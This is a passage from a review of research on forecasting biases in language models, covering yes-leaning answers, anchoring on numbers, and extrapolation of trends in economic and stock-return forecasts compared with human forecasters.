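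The score measures a model's tendency to answer yes, so these results show that post-training changes how readily a model assigns a high probability to whatever the question names, not that it makes models hopeful. Post-training also doesn't reliably make the answers more consistent. Five of the eleven assistants scored closer to zero than their base models, and six scored further away. Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 to almost exactly zero, but Qwen3-4B went from near zero to −15.5.

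The eleven pairs provide less evidence than their number suggests. Models within a family have similar post-training, so the nine Qwen and Llama pairs mostly compare two developers' methods. Some base models also often failed to follow the answer format, so only about 60% of the answers from the two Llama 3.1 base models and 11% of those from the Mistral base model were usable.

In a separate test, Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and told it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, and they concluded that the warning had removed only about a third of the ten-point Skew score. But a change in the average estimate cannot be compared directly with Skew, which adds two answers together. If both answers fell by 3.5 points, Skew would fall by seven. If GPT-5.4 had done exactly what the warning asked, lowering its estimates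 of success and raising its estimates of failure by the same amount, Skew would not have changed.

The same problem affects a small trial in which seven models rated how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, how strongly they would recommend the alternative. Six of the seven had negative scores, the lowest about −70, and Cho and Koshiyama interpret these negative scores as caution. A score of −70 means the two ratings added up to 30 out of a possible 200, so the model gave low ratings to both acting and not acting.

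### Bots that forecast too high

Tournament questions have real outcomes, so they can show whether forecasts are too high. In Metaculus's contest for the third quarter of 2024, events with a median forecast of 29% from nine leading bots happened only 12% of the time, which Metaculus called a "positive bias". On the five questions where the bots did worst relative to professional forecasters, the bots had forecast between 70% and 75%, and all five resolved No. The highest fifth of the professionals' forecasts were also too high on average, at 83% for events that happened 72% of the time.

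Metaculus also asked sets of questions whose answers had to be consistent. For instance, the probability that the total value of all cryptocurrencies would exceed $1.5 trillion must equal the probability that it would be between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion plus the probability that it would exceed $2 trillion. On average, the professionals' probabilities for the two parts added up to 1.02 times their probability for the whole, and the bot team's added up to 1.24 times. A tendency to answer yes would cause this, because it would inflate two probabilities in the sum but only one for the whole. Hedging would too, because pulling all three probabilities towards 50% also adds more to the two parts than to the whole.

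The calibration result also has several possible explanations. About 70% of the questions on Metaculus's main feed resolve No, because question writers tend to ask whether something new will happen. A bot that found no useful information about a batch of such questions and answered 50% to all of them would overestimate the probability of the named event by 20 points on average, because it ignored how rarely such events happen. It would appear to lean towards yes. If someone reworded every question to ask whether things would stay the same, the same answers would make the bot appear to lean towards no.

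The same doubt applies to the errors of three models that Spiro tested on 568 settled Metaculus questions. The average error, measured as outcome minus forecast, was −0.118 for GPT-4o, −0.071 for Claude Sonnet and −0.140 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. (Spiro subtracts the outcome from the forecast, so the paper prints these as positive numbers.) On average, all three models gave the named events too high a probability. Hedging alone would have to be extreme to cause this. If 30% of the questions resolved Yes, GPT-4o would have had to move its probabilities well over halfway to 50% to produce its average error. But nobody asked the models the opposite questions, so we can't tell from these results whether the models lean towards yes or don't know the base rate.

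The pattern did not hold one season later. In the last quarter of 2024 the best bot, which combined GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was well calibrated according to Metaculus, which by then described the previous season's team as underconfident instead of positively biased. This bot's largest disagreements with the professionals even ran the other way. On the five questions where it did worst against them and the five where it did best, its forecast was lower than theirs every time. For example, it gave Nvidia a 3% chance of being the world's most valuable company at the end of the year, against the professionals' 72%, partly because it had the wrong figure for the company's current value. (Nvidia did not finish first.)

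The improvement may come more from the instructions than from the models. The bot's prompt stated that only 35% of Metaculus questions resolve Yes and that the model had been overconfident in the past.

Some bot makers still worried about the problem in 2025. Metaculus reports that one entrant in that year's second-quarter contest withheld every forecast above 50% to avoid positive bias, and regretted it because rival bots earned points by answering those questions correctly. That season 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, so high forecasts hurt a bot's score more than usual. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that recalibrating the bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 improved their Brier score by 0.016. The forecasts were therefore somewhat miscalibrated, but this result doesn't show whether they were too high, too low or too extreme. In the *FutureEval spring results* of 2026,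 the share of questions resolving No had dropped to 67%, so a bot that forecast the same way in both years would have looked less biased towards yes in 2026.

### Models that lean towards no

Survey researchers know that people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, a habit they call acquiescence. One explanation is that respondents find it impolite to contradict whoever wrote the questionnaire. If language models learned this habit from people, they should lean towards answering yes.

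*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether models tend to answer yes to questions about legal texts. In English, they leaned towards no. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) gave 29 models logic puzzles about words such as "probably" and "might". For example, if Ann will probably come to the party, it follows that she might come but not that she is certain to. Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions whose correct answer was yes and its accuracy on those whose correct answer was no, so a model that always answered yes would score zero. Only nine models beat chance. Some of the others strongly favoured yes, and some strongly favoured no.

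Accuracy differed by as much as 64 percentage points between questions with the same meaning, such as whether a conclusion is "incorrect" and whether it is "not correct". Wording may affect OptimismBench too. Its failure questions are mostly the success questions with a "not" added, so part of a model's score may come from how it handles negation.

Neither study had models make forecasts, and a model that favours the word "no" in a logic puzzle may not give low probabilities to future events. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that models have simply inherited human acquiescence, because people tend to answer yes, while the models' biases have no common direction. Research on whether models favour the status quo is also mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* describes one set of experiments in which models preferred change on average and another in which they preferred the status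 quo. Since "yes" usually means change in a forecasting question, a preference for change would look like a tendency to answer yes.

### ChatGPT and DeepSeek on Chinese companies

Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, tested models on a task closer to the work of analysts. They asked ChatGPT 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 to forecast the share price and earnings per share of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The target date was 31 December 2024, about six months after both models' training data ended.

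ChatGPT's forecasts were more optimistic than DeepSeek's. Its share price forecasts were 2.4 yuan higher on average, or about 12.5% of the average actual price. Its earnings forecasts were higher by 0.4 yuan per share, or 68% of average actual earnings. ChatGPT's absolute errors were also 12% larger for prices and 68% larger for earnings, which suggests that its higher forecasts did not reflect better information.

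Chinese media cover many of these companies closely, while American media hardly mention them. ChatGPT's relative optimism was greatest where American coverage, especially of bad news, was thin. For Chinese companies that also list their shares in the United States, and so publish more in English, the gap in optimism was about 30% smaller for prices and 55% smaller for earnings.

Cao and colleagues then gave both models summaries of all the Chinese-language news about each company from the previous two years. The gap between the models' forecasts became statistically indistinguishable from zero. DeepSeek's forecasts barely changed, while ChatGPT's fell, as expected if only ChatGPT had lacked the information. The models' forecasts were also similar for American companies and for invented companies with Chinese-sounding names, so ChatGPT does not raise its forecast whenever a name looks Chinese.

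Missing information explains these results better than wishful thinking does. When American media missed good news, ChatGPT was more pessimistic than DeepSeek. The results also reverse a well-known human bias, the tendency of investors to favour companies from their own country.

That does not rule out bias in ChatGPT. A forecaster who knows that bad news from Shenzhen rarely reaches the English-language press should not take the lack of bad news as a good sign, and should forecast close to the average for similar companies. ChatGPT's forecasts were higher, as if the news it had learned from were complete. People make the same mistake, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman summed up as "what you see is all there is". An American analyst who read only American newspapers might forecast too high for the same reason. Cao and colleagues also find a hint that ChatGPT's errors have spread to such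 analysts, as discussed in a later section.

The comparison also measures one model against another rather than against actual outcomes. Agreement about American companies shows that neither model is more optimistic than the other, but both could be too optimistic by the same amount, as analysts often are. The section on extrapolation covers studies that compare forecasts of stock returns with actual returns, where optimism is hard to separate from the habit of projecting past returns forward.

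## Anchoring on a starting number

A person or model is anchored when they adjust too little from a starting number that should get little or no weight. Anchoring can raise or lower a forecast, depending on which number the forecaster saw first, whereas optimism raises the forecast for a good outcome.

Many starting numbers deserve weight. If 8% of similar companies default each year, a forecaster should start near 8% and move far from it only on good evidence. Another forecaster's estimate can also be informative, so moving towards it can be sensible (the section on herding covers models that see a crowd's or an analyst's forecast). To isolate anchoring, a researcher shows the forecaster an uninformative number, varies it, and checks whether the forecast changes with it.

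The usual measure is the anchoring index:

(median estimate after the high number − median estimate after the low number) / (high number − low number).

An index of 0 means the forecaster ignored the number, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the number did. In the best-known experiment, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, so the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

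### Anchors in professional forecasts

Professional forecasters don't consult wheels, but they do see last month's figures. Sean Campbell and Steven Sharpe tested in 2009 whether economists' consensus forecasts of monthly US data stay too close to recent releases. Suppose the consensus gives weight *λ* to the best available forecast and 1 − *λ* to the average of recent releases. The forecast error (outcome minus forecast) is then, on average,

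(1 − *λ*)/*λ* × (forecast − recent average).

Suppose employers have recently added 200,000 jobs a month and the evidence now points to 100,000. A forecaster with *λ* = 0.7 predicts 130,000, which differs from the recent average by −70,000. The expected error (outcome minus forecast) is 0.43 times that difference, or −30,000. If the forecaster gave past releases the right weight, the difference between the forecast and the recent average would not predict the error.

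Campbell and Sharpe found the anchoring pattern in most of the series they examined. Random noise in the forecasts can't explain it, because noise lowers the measured slope, as it also does in regressions of errors on revisions. Bond traders seem to have known about the bias, since interest rates reacted mainly to the part of each surprise that the bias didn't make predictable.

Ling Cen, Gilles Hilary and John Wei reported in 2013 that stock analysts' forecasts of a company's earnings per share are pulled towards the industry median. The forecasts were too high for companies below the median and too low for companies above it. Unlike profit margin, earnings per share depends on how many shares a company has issued, so the industry median is not a reasonable base rate. Splitting each share in two, for example, cuts a company's earnings per share by half without changing its business. Analysts'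 forecasts tended to become more optimistic after such splits, as expected if they were adjusting too little from the industry figure.

### Does an irrelevant number move a language model?

Starting numbers shifted the answers of older models. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o high and low hints before the same questions, and in 151 of 162 comparisons the high hint led to the higher answer. The same year, Jeremy Nguyen found that mentioning a high or low value beforehand shifted the forecasts of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Gemini Pro.

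However, a starting number may be a hint worth following. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, ran one test in which the number could be read as a hint and another in which it had nothing to do with the question. In the first, the model said whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given figure, and then estimated it. In the second, a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" came before a question about something else, such as the weight of a pelican. Eleven models answered each version of each question up to 100 times.

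On the higher-or-lower questions, GPT-4o had an average index of 0.34, Qwen3-235B 0.32 and DeepSeek-R1 0.28. Huang and colleagues put the usual human range at 0.4 to 0.6, and several smaller models fell within or just above it. These figures somewhat overstate anchoring because the average uses absolute values. A model with an index of +0.2 on one question and −0.2 on another would average 0.2 instead of zero.

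The unrelated sentences had less effect on the larger models. They substantially changed GPT-4o's answers on 13% of questions and Qwen3-235B's on 5%, compared with 68% for Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model. Some of these changes may not be anchoring, because the test counted any significant change of more than 20%, whether towards the number or away from it.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* offers a cleaner comparison because its prompts attributed the same numbers to either an unrelated random-number generator or a reliable reference source. It used 50 factual questions, each with a high number (1.5 times the true answer) and a low number (the true answer divided by 1.5). The index here uses logarithms so that questions about large and small quantities count equally.

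| Model | Index, random number (95% interval) | Index, "reliable" number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low setting | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high setting | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 |

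An index of 0.43 means that GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates were about 42% higher after the high number than after the low one, since 2.25 to the power 0.43 is about 1.42. When the number was random, its estimates were slightly lower after the high number. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 therefore seem to distinguish a number that might be informative from one that isn't, as a rational forecaster would and as Tversky and Kahneman's participants failed to do. The results for the last two models are too imprecise to show anything.

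Factual questions may be too easy a test. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models already knew 70% to 85% of the answers to the pilot questions, whereas a forecaster can't know the answer in advance. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a result of Owusu and Feldman that models resist an anchor when they are confident and follow it when they are unsure, whether or not they are right. A model that ignores a random number when asked about fjords might therefore still follow one when asked about next year's oil price.

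Models also treat numbers in a task's instructions as information. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4 and two Claude models reported roughly as many errors in a text as the prompt said there were, even when the stated count was wrong. Two Gemini models still reported too few. A model that follows a user's count relies too much on a source, which is a different mistake from following a random number from a wheel. There is less reason to treat numbers placed inside images as information. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) added numbers from 0 to 10 to 700 images and found that they explained between 18% and 77% of the variance in the scores that six models gave the images. The models included small ones such as Gemma-4-E4B, so the largest models might not do as badly.

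#### Reasoning models

Huang and colleagues found the least anchoring in their two reasoning models. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones as buyers in simulated price negotiations, where the seller's opening price was the anchor. According to the summary in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation*, the reasoning models anchored less. But comparisons between different models can't show that reasoning reduced the anchoring, because the models also differ in size and training.

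Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning on and off, and compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from DeepSeek and Qwen. The models read business scenarios with and without an anchor and chose an answer from a scale of 7 or 11 options. Answers moved towards the anchor by an average of 16% of the scale. The shift ranged from 11% to 20% across the seven models, and it did not reliably shrink as they reasoned more.

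This is better evidence about reasoning itself, but it comes from five anchoring scenarios, and the models reasoned fairly little. GPT-5.1 generated under 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per answer, and Claude averaged at most 620. A number in a business scenario may also look like a hint about what someone expects, which would partly explain why it shifted these models' answers when a number from a random-number generator didn't shift those of the newer models in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation*.

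### A live test on economic data

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, tested models on nowcasting, which means estimating a statistic for the current or previous month before the government publishes it. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-80B searched the web and made a new estimate every hour for sixteen US series, including output, consumer prices, unemployment, retail sales and house building. The main test covered data for November 2025 to March 2026. The human benchmark was the median forecast in Bloomberg's survey of professional economists.

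Zhao and colleagues scored the models by how well their departures from the consensus predicted how share prices reacted to each release. A score of zero means a model did as well as the consensus. GPT-5 scored +0.004, a statistical tie with the consensus, while Claude and Qwen3-235B scored about −0.03 and Qwen3-80B scored −0.12.

Inflation accounted for much of the shortfall. Zhao and colleagues call this the "anchored-inflation floor", using "anchored" in the economist's sense of inflation expectations that stay near the central bank's target, not to mean that the models stayed too close to a starting number. Inflation is easier to predict when expectations are anchored. The Bloomberg consensus was within 0.1 percentage points of the published consumer price inflation rate in four of the five months, so the models had little room to improve on it.

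March 2026 is more revealing, because energy prices rose 10.9% in one month and pushed annual consumer price inflation to 3.3%. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was only 2.6%. The table gives each model's forecasts of the 3.3% figure. Errors are outcome minus forecast, the opposite of the sign Zhao and colleagues use.

| Model | Median forecast, 2–7 April | Last forecast before release | Final error |
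|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.50% | 3.30% | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.65% | 3.42% | −0.12 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.10% | 3.20% | +0.10 |
| Qwen3-80B | 2.65% | 2.70% | +0.60 |

On 8 April, two days before the release, a government report showed that gasoline stocks had fallen more than analysts expected, and the Federal Reserve published minutes that warned of higher inflation. GPT-5 raised its forecast that day, but Qwen3-80B's forecast stayed between 2.6% and 2.7% throughout. In a simulated betting exercise, the winning range was 2.8% or more. The Bloomberg consensus was in that range, but all 128 of Qwen3-80B's hourly bets missed it.

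The economists also better predicted the effect of gasoline prices on retail sales, which rose 1.7% in March. The consensus was 1.4%, while all four models forecast between 0.4% and 0.6%. Zhao and colleagues report two similar cases, in durable goods orders and industrial production, where a series reversed sharply and every model's forecast stayed too close to the recent trend. This resembles what Campbell and Sharpe found in economists. However, Zhao and colleagues picked these as the clearest cases, and even a rational forecaster will usually have predicted too small a change in the cases with the largest surprises. The regression on all the releases would be a fairer test.

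Qwen3-235B's unemployment forecast was the most resistant to change in the study. It stayed at 3.9% for both February and March, while the actual rate was 4.3% to 4.4%. The US rate had been 3.9% in early 2024, so the model may have been repeating a figure from its training data even though newer ones were available through a web search. Unlike a number from a slot machine, an old unemployment rate is relevant to the forecast, but it deserves almost no weight once newer figures are available.

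### The central bank's target as a prior

The Federal Reserve aims for 2% inflation, and a forecaster who stays near 2% may be anchored or may be making sensible use of the bank's record. It depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Suppose inflation usually lies within about one point of the target, which we can treat as a standard deviation of 1, and other evidence points to 3.3% with a standard deviation of *s*. If the two sources of information are independent and normally distributed, the best forecast gives the target a weight of

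*s*² / (*s*² + 1).

Three years ahead, the other evidence is weak. With *s* = 2 the target gets a weight of 80%, and the best forecast is about 2.3%. A few days before a release, *s* might be 0.1. The target then gets a weight of 1%, and the best forecast is about 3.29%. (The bank's target refers to a slightly different price index, which doesn't affect the argument.)

The March forecasts were of the second kind. Annual inflation for March 2026 compares that month's prices with those of March 2025, and by April the government had published the price index up to February. Only one month's change was unknown, and gasoline prices gave a good indication of it. Staying near a long-run rate was therefore a mistake. The rate Qwen3-80B stayed near was probably not the target, since its forecasts centred on 2.65%, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that it was tracking core inflation. Its failure to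 revise could equally be a slow response to news, which a later section covers.

To separate anchoring on an inflation target from a reasonable prior, a researcher could describe an invented country to a model, include its full price history up to last month, and change only the central bank's target from 2% to 4%. The change should raise a rational inflation forecast for three years ahead but barely move one for this month.

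## Extrapolating recent trends

Some of the nowcasts in the previous section stayed too close to the recent trend when a series turned. How much weight to give recent figures depends on how long changes in the series usually last. If unemployment rises this month, it will probably still be high next month, but a jump in a share price this week is almost no help in predicting next week's change. Forecasters who extrapolate treat changes as longer-lasting than they are.

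Economists often study this with a series in which each value equals a fraction of the last one plus a random shock:

next value = *ρ* × last value + shock,

where the values are distances from the long-run average. The fraction *ρ* (rho) is the persistence of the series. At *ρ* = 0, the past is no help and the best forecast is the average. At *ρ* = 1, every shock is permanent and the best forecast is the last value.

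Suppose *ρ* is 0.2 and the last value was 10 above average. The best forecast is then 2 above average. A forecaster who acts as if *ρ* were 0.6 predicts 6 above average, so the average error is −4. This would appear as overreaction in the regression of errors on revisions. Because *ρ* applies once per period, the best forecast is 0.4 above average two periods ahead and practically at the average five periods ahead.

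A researcher can measure how persistent a forecaster thinks a series is by regressing the forecasts on the last observed values. If someone forecasts 6 after seeing 10 and 3 after seeing 5, the slope is 0.6. If the slope is higher than the series' true persistence, the regression doesn't show why. The forecaster may believe that shocks last longer than they do, or may be anchored on the last value.

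### The same artificial series for people and models

In *Overreaction in Expectations*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023) had people forecast series of this kind, with persistence ranging from 0 to 1. Each participant saw a graph of 40 past values and then made forecasts for 40 rounds, learning the true value after each round. People gave the latest value too much weight, especially for less persistent series and for forecasts further ahead.

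Always repeating the last value can produce part of this pattern. A forecaster who does this has a perceived persistence of 1 for every series, which is far too high when *ρ* is 0 and correct when *ρ* is 1. A model that errs most on the least persistent series may therefore be insensitive to persistence. The better test of sensitivity is how much its forecasts change when *ρ* changes.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, repeated the experiment with six models, using 100 simulated series for each of six values of *ρ*. The models received the graphs as images and made five rounds of forecasts per series. In forecasts one period ahead, the perceived persistence of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro was close to the true value at every level of *ρ*. As people do, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overestimated persistence, especially when it was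 low. Qwen3-32B did the same in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), until further training removed the bias, as a later section describes.

Bini and colleagues conclude that larger models have more rational beliefs. Their Claude and Gemini results fit this, but their GPT result may not. They treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, and GPT-4o scores slightly higher than GPT-4 on the general knowledge test they list. GPT-4o is also newer, so the GPT result may instead show a newer model doing worse than an older one.

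Five periods ahead, the three larger models also overestimated persistence, again mostly when true persistence was low. Bini and colleagues' measure may exaggerate this error. They calculate perceived persistence as the fifth root of the estimated slope, because the correct slope five periods ahead is *ρ*⁵. With *ρ* = 0.2, the correct slope is 0.0003. If a model's forecast is 0.1 above average after a value 10 above average, its slope is 0.01, which has a fifth root of about 0.4. Its perceived persistence is then twice the true one, although its forecast is off by less than 0.1 in a series whose shocks have a standard deviation of 20.

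In another version, Bini and colleagues told the three larger models the formula for the series and that *ρ* was between 0 and 1, but not its value. The models' forecasts one period ahead became more biased, in the same direction as people's, although Afrouzi and colleagues had found that this information made no difference to people. Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information made the models forecast worse. The models may also have used a typical textbook value of *ρ* instead of estimating it from the graph.

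### Lasting and passing changes in demand

A shop that sells 40 more coats than expected has to judge whether demand has risen for good. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, studied this problem with series that contain both temporary shocks, which affect one period, and permanent shocks, which shift the level of demand. They varied the size of both. The best forecast follows the rule

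new forecast = old forecast + *α* × (latest demand − old forecast),

where *α* is the share of the latest surprise that the forecaster treats as lasting. If *q* is the variance of the permanent shocks divided by the variance of the temporary ones, the best value in the long run is

*α* = (√(*q*² + 4*q*) − *q*) / 2.

In a stable environment with no permanent shocks, *q* and *α* are both 0. In the least stable environment, the permanent shocks are four times as large as the temporary ones, so *q* is 16 and *α* is 0.94. Kremer and colleagues found that people react too much in stable environments and too little in unstable ones.

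Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave the task to 11 models, none of them a reasoning model, and all 11 showed both errors. But this is an easy test to pass. A model that used an *α* of 0.5 everywhere would also react too much in the stable environment and too little in the unstable one, without noticing any difference between them. The values of *α* are more informative:

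| Forecaster | Stable (best: 0) | Unstable (best: 0.94) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Llama adapted to the environment about as much as people did, which is evidence that its bias varies with the same conditions as theirs. The other three models adapted much less.

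GPT-4 and DeepSeek also differed from people in where they made their largest errors. The models made theirs in the unstable environment, and people made theirs in the stable one. If people had used their average *α* throughout, their mean squared error would have been about 42% above the minimum in the stable environment, where they overreacted to noise, and less than 1% above it in the unstable one. For GPT-4, the same calculation gives about 9% and 68%, with the larger error coming from underreacting to real changes.

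### Ranking shares by last week's returns

Extrapolation works less well for share returns, because they barely persist. Over a few weeks they tend to reverse slightly, so shares that have recently done well go on to do a little worse than those that have done badly.

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, compared GPT-4o with people on Forcerank, a website where users ranked ten shares by how well they expected them to do in the coming week. GPT-4o received the weekly returns of the same shares for the previous 12 weeks, without the companies' names, for 1,283 contests from 2016 and 2017. The table converts the regression results into the effect of a past return that was five percentage points higher:

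| Week of the higher return | People's ranking | GPT-4o's ranking | Actual return next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week | +0.63 places | +1.94 places | +0.06 points |
| Two weeks ago | +0.12 places | +0.15 places | −0.15 points |
| Three weeks ago | +0.11 places | +0.10 places | −0.20 points |
| Four weeks ago | +0.13 places | +0.04 places | −0.14 points |

Both people and GPT-4o ranked shares higher if they had recently done well, and both relied mostly on the latest week. Actual returns reversed after two to four weeks, while the effect of last week's return was too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-4o's main mistake was therefore to rank shares by last week's return, which carried almost no information about future returns. In a regression that used ranks instead of returns, last week's ranking explained most of GPT-4o's ranking, and the 12 past weeks together explained 84% of the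 variation in its rankings, compared with 10% for people.

The rankings don't establish that GPT-4o extrapolates three times as strongly as people. The Forcerank users could also use news and their knowledge of the companies, whereas GPT-4o had only the returns, although adding company data such as revenue and price-earnings ratios to the prompt hardly changed its reliance on last week's returns. Rankings also show only the order of a forecaster's expectations. A forecaster who expects last week's winner to do 0.01 points better than the others ranks it the same as one who expects it to do 5 points better.

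Memorization is unlikely to explain this pattern, because GPT-4o relied on the previous week's return about as much in simulated contests from April to November 2024, after its training data ended, as in contests from 2023. The pattern also isn't specific to shares, since the results were similar when the prompt described the same numbers as changes in companies' cash flow.

Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 12 months of returns on the S&P 500 share index and asked whether the market would rise, fall or stay level over the next six months. The latest month had the largest effect on the answer, as it did in a long-running survey of individual investors. Past returns did not, however, predict how the market moved next. OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro extrapolated to a similar degree.

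#### Does the extrapolation depend on the series?

To find out, Chen and colleagues replaced the real market returns with simulated ones whose persistence (*ρ*) ranged from −0.9, where good and bad months tend to alternate, to 0.9, where they come in long runs. The middle column below shows how much a forecaster who knows the process should change a forecast of the total return over the next six months when the latest return is one point above average. This equals *ρ* + *ρ*² + … + *ρ*⁶.

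| Persistence | Justified effect on the six-month forecast | GPT-4o's coefficient on the latest return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +4.2 points | 6.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 6.4 |
| −0.9 | −0.2 points | 5.9 |

The last two columns should rise and fall together, even though they are in different units because GPT-4o answered only up, down or no change. But GPT-4o's response hardly changed. Chen and colleagues note that its overreaction is larger for less persistent series, "consistent with human behavior". However, GPT-4o produced that pattern by responding almost the same way to every series, and a forecaster who always repeated the last value would produce it too. GPT-4o errs in the same direction as people, but the result gives little reason to think that its error depends on persistence in the same way.

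People's rankings responded almost twice as strongly to a loss in the latest week as to a gain of the same size, while GPT-4o's responded slightly more strongly to a gain.

### Optimism about returns

Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to forecast the next month's return on individual shares, giving it up to ten years of monthly returns for each. They sampled 500 cases, each pairing one share with one month between 1926 and 2023. GPT-4o's forecasts averaged 2.00%, while the past returns it was given averaged 1.38% and the actual returns averaged 1.12%. Individual returns are so noisy that the forecasts' average error of 0.88 points too high could be due to chance (p = 0.11), but an earlier run with 10,000 cases had found a similar and clearly significant gap.

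Extrapolation doesn't easily explain these forecasts. Projecting the historical average forward would have given a forecast of 1.38%. Projecting the latest month would have produced many negative forecasts, since share prices often fall, but fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's forecasts were negative. Having so few is reasonable in itself, because investors rarely expect to lose money on a share they hold. But the forecasts were too high on average, which fits optimism better than extrapolation.

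When asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, GPT-4o gave a mean answer of 4.11%. At that rate, an investment would grow more than a hundredfold in ten years, so the model may have misunderstood the question.

Newer models seem to lean the same way. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) let frontier models look up prices and news for S&P 500 companies and found that they predicted gains far more often than gains occurred. This is weaker evidence of optimism than an average forecast that is too high. If every share has a 55% chance of rising, a forecaster who always makes the best guess will predict a gain every time. The paper also found that the models predicted much smaller moves than actually occurred. Good forecasters do this too, because nobody can predict the random part of a return.

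#### Ranges that are too narrow

For each share, GPT-4o also gave a low return, with a 10% chance that the result would be lower, and a high return, with a 10% chance that it would be higher. The actual return should fall between them 80% of the time, but did so only 69% of the time. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of past returns would have contained it 78% of the time.

More returns fell above GPT-4o's range (19%) than below it (11%). Its average range was almost symmetrical, from −10.8% to +10.3%, whereas the corresponding percentiles in the data were −10.7% and +14.1%. GPT-4o was too pessimistic about the best outcomes, even though it was too optimistic about the average return.

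Its ranges were still much better than those of company finance chiefs in a 2013 study by Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey. The executives' 80% ranges for the stock market's return contained the actual return only 36% of the time. The comparison is loose, because the executives forecast the whole market and were not shown a table of past returns.

These figures also changed between versions of the paper. In the 2024 version of *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, GPT-4o's ranges captured 77% of returns. The larger sample explains little of the difference, since the historical percentiles captured about the same share in both versions (79% and 78%). The ranges may have become narrower, perhaps because OpenAI updated the model without changing its name.

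#### Price charts and return charts

A chart of a share's price and a chart of its monthly returns contain the same information, but Markus Glaser, Zwetelina Iliewa and Martin Weber reported in 2019 that people expect lower returns after seeing the return chart. Chen and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-4o, whose forecasts were 1.76 percentage points higher with return charts and fell below the historical average with price charts. People are more optimistic when asked for a future return instead of a future price, but this made little difference to GPT-4o's forecasts.

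*ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Green, lists framing effects among the human biases that models share, though it notes that the effect of the charts is "opposite to humans". GPT-4o and people are both sensitive to presentation, but if GPT-4o had copied the human bias, it should have responded to the charts in the same direction as people do.

The format of the data also affected how much GPT-4o extrapolated. When it ranked the Forcerank shares from price charts instead of tables of returns, last week's return had only about a sixth as much effect on its rankings, and the effect of earlier returns declined gradually the further back they were. Weekly returns are difficult to read off a daily price chart, which may explain much of the change.

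### Fast growth and more capable models

The models in these experiments are mostly from 2023 and 2024. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that newer models extrapolate more on series that grow faster and faster but may suddenly turn, such as an epidemic that slows once it runs out of people to infect. The researchers tested models on simulated epidemics and on real data about COVID-19, measles, house prices and hyperinflation. More capable models made worse forecasts of the range of possible outcomes. These models placed the top of the range too high, as if the growth would continue, while the bottom stayed about the same.

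People tend to make the opposite mistake with this kind of growth. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed that people greatly underestimate exponential growth when they extend a series. The two results are not directly comparable, because Wagenaar and Sagaria asked for single estimates and the models' error was at the top of the range. Still, the results don't support the idea that stronger models extrapolate growth because people do.

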